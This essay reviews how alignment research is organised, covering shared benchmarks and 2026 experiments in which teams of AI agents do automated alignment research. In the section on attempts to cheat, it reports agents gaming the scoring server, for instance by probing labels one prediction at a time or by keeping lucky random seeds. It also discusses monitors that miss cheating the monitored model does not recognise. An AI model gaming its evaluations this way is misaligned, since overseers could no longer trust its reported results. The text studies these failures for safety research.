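In a smaller project, participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic worked with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to write over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and the scenarios exposed contradictions in the written rules that developers give their models. The project began as an evaluation, but it also gave researchers the new problem of how to write rules that don't conflict.

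### Whether common standards would narrow the field

A standard test can influence research more than its designers intend, because someone has to decide what counts as a good score. Suppose two models face 100 hard questions. The cautious one answers 30, with 10 right and 20 wrong, and the bold one answers 95, with 40 right and 55 wrong. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the cautious model scores −10 and the bold one −15. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, the cautious model scores 0 and the bold one 12.5. These numbers are invented, but Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models differed in much the same way. If the industry settled on one penalty, developers would have less reason to explore the kind of model that scores worse under it.

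Researchers would probably work to improve the score too, as many sparse autoencoder researchers did. An official standard backed by auditors would attract even more effort than an informal one. Theoretical agendas would gain nothing from it, since they may have no model to test for years.

In monitoring, for example, a strict rule against training a model on its own reasoning would guard against one of the dangers Korbak and colleagues describe. But it could also have discouraged the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which suggest that the right kind of training may keep reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues themselves warned that firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its present form might get in the way of better safety methods.

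However, rivalry is useful only if people can tell who is winning, and much of alignment research lacks that feedback. A common test can provide some of it. A small group can use the test to show that its unusual method beats a large company's, and companies have a harder time reporting only the tests on which their own models do well.

Free software makes this more practical. Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models, and Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released Bloom, which measures how often and how severely models show a behaviour that a researcher describes. They published results for four behaviours on 16 models. The scores agreed well with human labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. This is some evidence that such tests measure something real, although a deliberately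 misaligned model may be easier to detect than one misaligned by accident.

This is a good case for sharing tests, particularly tests that measure results and leave developers free to choose their methods. Developers can meet a rule that a model must not sabotage its user's work through better training, monitoring or some approach that nobody has tried. Requiring every model to have a readable chain of thought favours one agenda, and companies should be readier to revise that rule as the evidence changes. Tests of results also favour methods that work on today's models, so they are better suited to auditing a release than to deciding which agendas to fund.

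Competitors can also share testing software without all using the same tests. OpenAI thought that more standard software would make another round of mutual testing easier. If the companies adopted such software but kept writing their own questions, each could test the others' models with less effort and still look for failures that the others had not thought of.

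## 2026: experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers

Researchers can't rerun the history of alignment research to see what would have happened if MIRI had published everything or the large companies had pooled their staff. With AI agents, they can give several teams the same problem and computing budget, then change only where the agents start or whose results they see. The agents gain nothing from being first and have nothing to sell, so these experiments test planning and communication but not rivalry.

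### Nine agents and one problem

In Anthropic's April 2026 study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to find ways to train a strong model when the only labels came from a much weaker one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same problem, because people will be in the weak model's position if they ever have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

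The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. In the main task, the strong model learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(accuracy after training − weak model's accuracy)/(accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means the strong model is right about 65% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means about 79%.

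Each agent wrote code and trained models in its own workspace. The agents posted findings on a shared forum, kept their code in a shared store and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and had reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They also worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112.

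### Assigned and unassigned directions

Wen and colleagues ran two versions of a nine-agent team. In one, each agent received a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. In the other, the agents received no direction.

To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles (which combine several models) and self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current choices,

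H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of agents working in one family. If all nine agents choose the same family, H is 0 bits. If each chooses a different one, H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six choose self-training, two choose ensembles and one chooses data filtering, H is 0.39 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 1.22 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of families, which is 2.3 in this case.

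The agents without directions soon settled on a few families of methods, especially self-training. According to Anthropic, they still scored almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. The agents with directions kept their methods more varied, improved faster and finished at 0.97.

This is the most direct evidence so far that assigning researchers to different approaches can help with an alignment problem, but it comes from one team of each kind. The nine agents read the same forum, so their results were not independent, and a second pair of teams might have differed less. The study is not evidence against open communication, because the successful team shared its findings and code. That team's arrangement resembles the paid exploration that Wu and O'Connor recommend.

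More detailed planning made the results worse. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas, they clustered around self-training again, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. A fixed sequence of research steps also did worse than letting the agents decide, because it made them run full experiments before checking an idea's assumptions with a small test. These observations come from trial runs during development, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison. Wen and colleagues also report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. A planner who had assigned agents only to the directions that looked most promising would have missed those results.

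### Methods that did not transfer, and attempts to cheat

The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, about twice the human baseline for coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues tried only one method, and they suspect they measured Sonnet's own preferences too crudely. They also think the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the small models and datasets they worked with.

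The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of these methods and disqualified the cheating entries they found.

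Agents could submit as often as they liked, and some trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Because the agents made so many attempts on one test, the 0.97 result probably overstates how good the method is. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the agents found a real improvement.

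### A second test of different starting points

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger set of experiments with Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five agents tried to correct ten alignment failures in small open models, one failure at a time.

The jailbreak experiments compared three kinds of five-agent team, with seven runs of each. Teams received no human idea, one idea shared by all five agents, or five different ideas. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5 for those sharing one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three were near 0.4 bits, an effective 1.3 method families out of eight. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher at the end, but the scores did not differ reliably.

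This seems to contradict the April result, and the August comparison has the advantage of seven runs for each kind of team. But the instructions differed: the August agents received a complete method, had to try it first and could then drop it if something else clearly worked better. They also shared a literature survey, which may have led them to the same well-known remedies. Different starting points may help only if agents stay with them for a while, or only on problems without an established solution. Nobody has varied these conditions separately.

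The agents sometimes changed approach after converging. For two of the ten failures (jailbreaks and overconfident answers), they switched to another type of training midway through the run because it scored better. Across all ten, teams made about 80% of their eventual progress in the first quarter of the run.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried forcing agents to be original by having an AI judge reject any proposal it did not find surprising enough. For sycophancy, this improved the score the agents were trying to raise, but the winning model did worse in a separate audit of its behaviour. For power seeking, the score stayed about the same and the audit result was much better. When they removed the shared forum from a team working on sycophancy, its score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, but this was a single run, and repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by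 more than this drop.

### How much agents should see of one another's work

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of research, choosing what to propose. They had groups of agents discuss 20 topics and write more than 10,000 research proposals. For each arrangement of agents, they estimated the effective number of distinct ideas with a measure that matched experts' judgments of variety 87% of the time.

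Groups of agents playing junior researchers produced the equivalent of 8.1 distinct ideas, while groups playing experts from different fields produced 4.7. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. Groups with a senior leader also produced little variety. But in groups without a hierarchy, agents playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing juniors, so seniority alone was not the cause.

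In the paper, going from three agents to seven raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having agents write down their ideas before any discussion produced more variety at the start, and dividing them into subgroups kept them criticising one another for longer. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show whether the more varied groups would have discovered more.

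Success is easier to measure in *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where teams of five agents looked for the formula behind five rows of scientific data. The agents worked alone, in a ring, through a central agent, or with all of them seeing one another's answers from the previous round. Each team could make 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and Shi and colleagues tested the chosen formula on data the agents had not seen.

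The ring did worse than separate agents on 75 of the 100 problems, and on average its error was about twice as large. The other two arrangements did not differ clearly from working alone. The largest gain came from dividing the 50 attempts among ten separate agents instead of giving them all to one. This improved the result on 86 problems and cut the average error to about a fifth, although the typical gain was much smaller.

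The result also depended on how the team chose its final answer. Fully connected agents did about as well as separate ones when the team could choose from every formula it had proposed, but their average error was more than five times as large when it could choose only from the last round. The connected teams had presumably found good formulas and then dropped them. Most of these results come from a small model with 7 billion parameters, and even ten separate agents did better than simply guessing the average on only 38 problems. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the ring also did worse and the other comparisons were unclear.

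*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with people. It repeated Mason and Watts's search for the highest point of a hidden landscape on the same eight networks, using 16 copies of an open OpenAI model instead of people. Of the 7,680 opening guesses, 7,677 were the exact centre of the map. With nearly all the agents starting in the same place, the shape of the network made no clear difference.

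He and colleagues then added one sentence telling each agent to make its first guess at random. The average payoff rose by 9.4 points out of 100. Faster networks now did better than slower ones, as they had with people, but the average payoff varied by less than 3 points across all the networks.

### Where the experiments disagree

Chen, Tong and colleagues found that close contact reduces variety, while He and colleagues found that faster communication slightly improves results. Both can be true because the agents' tasks differ. Agents who write proposals get no feedback on whether an idea works, so they can only agree or disagree with one another. Agents who search a landscape see the payoff of every guess, so copying a neighbour with a high payoff often makes sense.

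The ring's poor performance in Shi's experiment does not clearly contradict Zollman's finding that the cycle was the most reliable network, because the two setups differ. Zollman's researchers all work at the same time and see evidence from two neighbours, while Shi's agents took turns and read only the previous agent's answer. An early bad answer could therefore pass from one agent to the next. The typical ring team produced two different formulas per problem, compared with eight or nine for separate agents.

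Agents also copy more than people do. In He's experiment, 77% to 86% of the agents' guesses after the first round were close to a neighbour's previous guess, compared with 54% for Mason and Watts's participants. People who copied more also tended to earn more, but this link was weak for the agents. By the last round, the agents were on average two or three squares apart, while the people were still ten apart. These agents seem to avoid repeating their neighbours much less than the people in Shore and colleagues' experiment did.

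### Problems with a score and the choice of an agenda

AI agents can already do useful alignment research on problems where the results can be graded. In the August study, the agents' top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

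Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a considerable improvement on April's failed transfer, though the test covered only failures that Anthropic could already measure.

The results depended heavily on the choice of test. One team worked on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take control of a model. When it had a single benchmark to improve, it closed 71% of the gap. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. Someone had to decide that prompt injection mattered and that several benchmarks together measured it well enough. The agents' success gives no evidence about how they would choose between researching prompt injection and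 researching agent foundations.

Results are harder to interpret in less tidy research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers three case studies by the organisation Arcadia Impact, warns that a score often fails to capture the alignment question behind it. Each run also produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of code, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

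TASTE is a closer test of choosing what to work on. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of the proposals that their ten researchers had rated. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance.

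Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. The whole test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the ranking of the models is unreliable.

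These results may underestimate both people and models. A reader of the forum post by Baig and colleagues calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models could not search the web. More importantly, the test measures agreement with experienced people, who may all be wrong. In the earlier example with ten researchers, splitting them between two approaches was worthwhile only if the field could later recognise the approach that worked about three times in four. Even if agreeing with experienced people meant being right, 77% agreement would barely reach that threshold and 60% would fall short.

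*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Agents would make rapid progress on the parts of the research that have a score, while people would still have to judge whether those parts together make a system safe.

### Do copies count as independent researchers?

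In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of one agent on the same task often stopped improving at very different scores, and that extra computing time did not close the gap. They tried splitting an agent into several copies at regular intervals. Each copy kept the files but started a new conversation, and the work continued from whichever copy scored best. On 13 tasks, this did 44% better than running separate agents throughout and keeping the best, with the same amount of computing. Copies of an agent can therefore be valuable as repeated attempts, particularly when a score shows which attempt to keep.

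Copies of an AI agent are less valuable as independent opinions. Suppose each of nine researchers has a 20% chance of thinking of an idea the field needs. If they are independent, the chance that at least one will think of it is 87%. Now suppose they are copies, and that half the time a gap in their training prevents all of them from thinking of it. If each has a 40% chance the rest of the time, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one will think of it is only 49%, and no number of extra copies could raise it above 50%.

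The same problem affects checking. In August, an Opus 4.8 monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of about 1,600 attempts by Opus 4.8 agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. But if the model doesn't recognise something as cheating, both the agent and the monitor could miss it.

Mixing models from different developers may help, but group structure still matters. When Chen, Tong and colleagues mixed models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, the ranking of group structures stayed the same.

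A team of agents and people may produce more varied ideas than either alone. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with recent human papers and found that agents arrived at the same research directions as people but rarely the same approaches. But people who all take advice from one model may end up with more similar ideas. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model suggest a project to each of 24 AI researchers, and four received a near-duplicate of someone else's. In a test with 95 researchers, taking account of what the model had already suggested to others reduced the overlap, and the projects suited each person almost as well.

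### Who gets the credit

An agent loses nothing by posting a half-finished result, because the credit goes to the people who wrote the paper. Wen and colleagues point out that agents also record every failure by default, which people seldom do. Teams of agents therefore avoid two of the problems that competition for credit causes among human researchers. The people who run these teams still compete for credit and can now produce results much faster.

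Suppose a researcher with AI agents can write a paper a week on a problem with a score, while a theoretical paper takes six months. If every paper earns the same credit, the researcher would get 26 times as much credit by working on the scored problem. Researchers would have a strong reason to leave theory, even if the field already had more than enough work on the scored problem.

Theoretical computer science has had to deal with AI-produced research early. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) writes that it is becoming more common for work done almost entirely by AI to be as good as papers at major conferences. Feige thinks conferences and journals should re-examine their roles and change their policies in response.

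Conferences could limit how many papers each person can submit. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author in 2027, but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. If papers earned credit only at ICLR, the scored problem in the example would earn ten times as much credit as theory over a year, instead of 26 times.

The submission limits may lead to fewer careless papers, but they also give newcomers less room to try an unusual idea alongside a safe one. They make it less rewarding to publish many small improvements to the same method, though people can still choose the topics where AI helps most. A conference could also ask authors to explain their work, which would give credit for understanding a result as well as for getting it first.

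### What carries over to people

A method that improves one benchmark may fail on another for the same problem, whether a person or an AI agent invented it. Many human researchers spent 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on a measure that was a poor guide to their usefulness. Before the work begins, a funder can require several different tests and keep one hidden.

Shi's result about final answers is also a reason to keep good records. A group that constantly discusses its ideas may abandon a good one and forget it, and a list of everything it has tried would let somebody return to that idea. Keeping the list takes little effort, and Akcigit and Liu's model already gives a reason to record failures.

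Assigning different starting points would probably help people less than it helped the April team. Researchers already differ in training and opinion, and Mason and Watts's participants, without any instructions, stayed more varied than the agents did. Newcomers who have taken the same course and read the same forum are the people most like a team of copies. A training programme could give each of them a different broad direction for a few months, let them share everything, and leave the details to them. It would have to protect those given an unpromising direction, since unlike agents they have careers to lose.

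None of these experiments shows what happens when researchers compete for credit. An experimenter could test this by rewarding agents for being first, letting them decide what to post on the forum, and comparing several such teams with teams that share a reward. Agents might not hide results the way people do, but the experiment would vary rivalry while keeping the problem the same.
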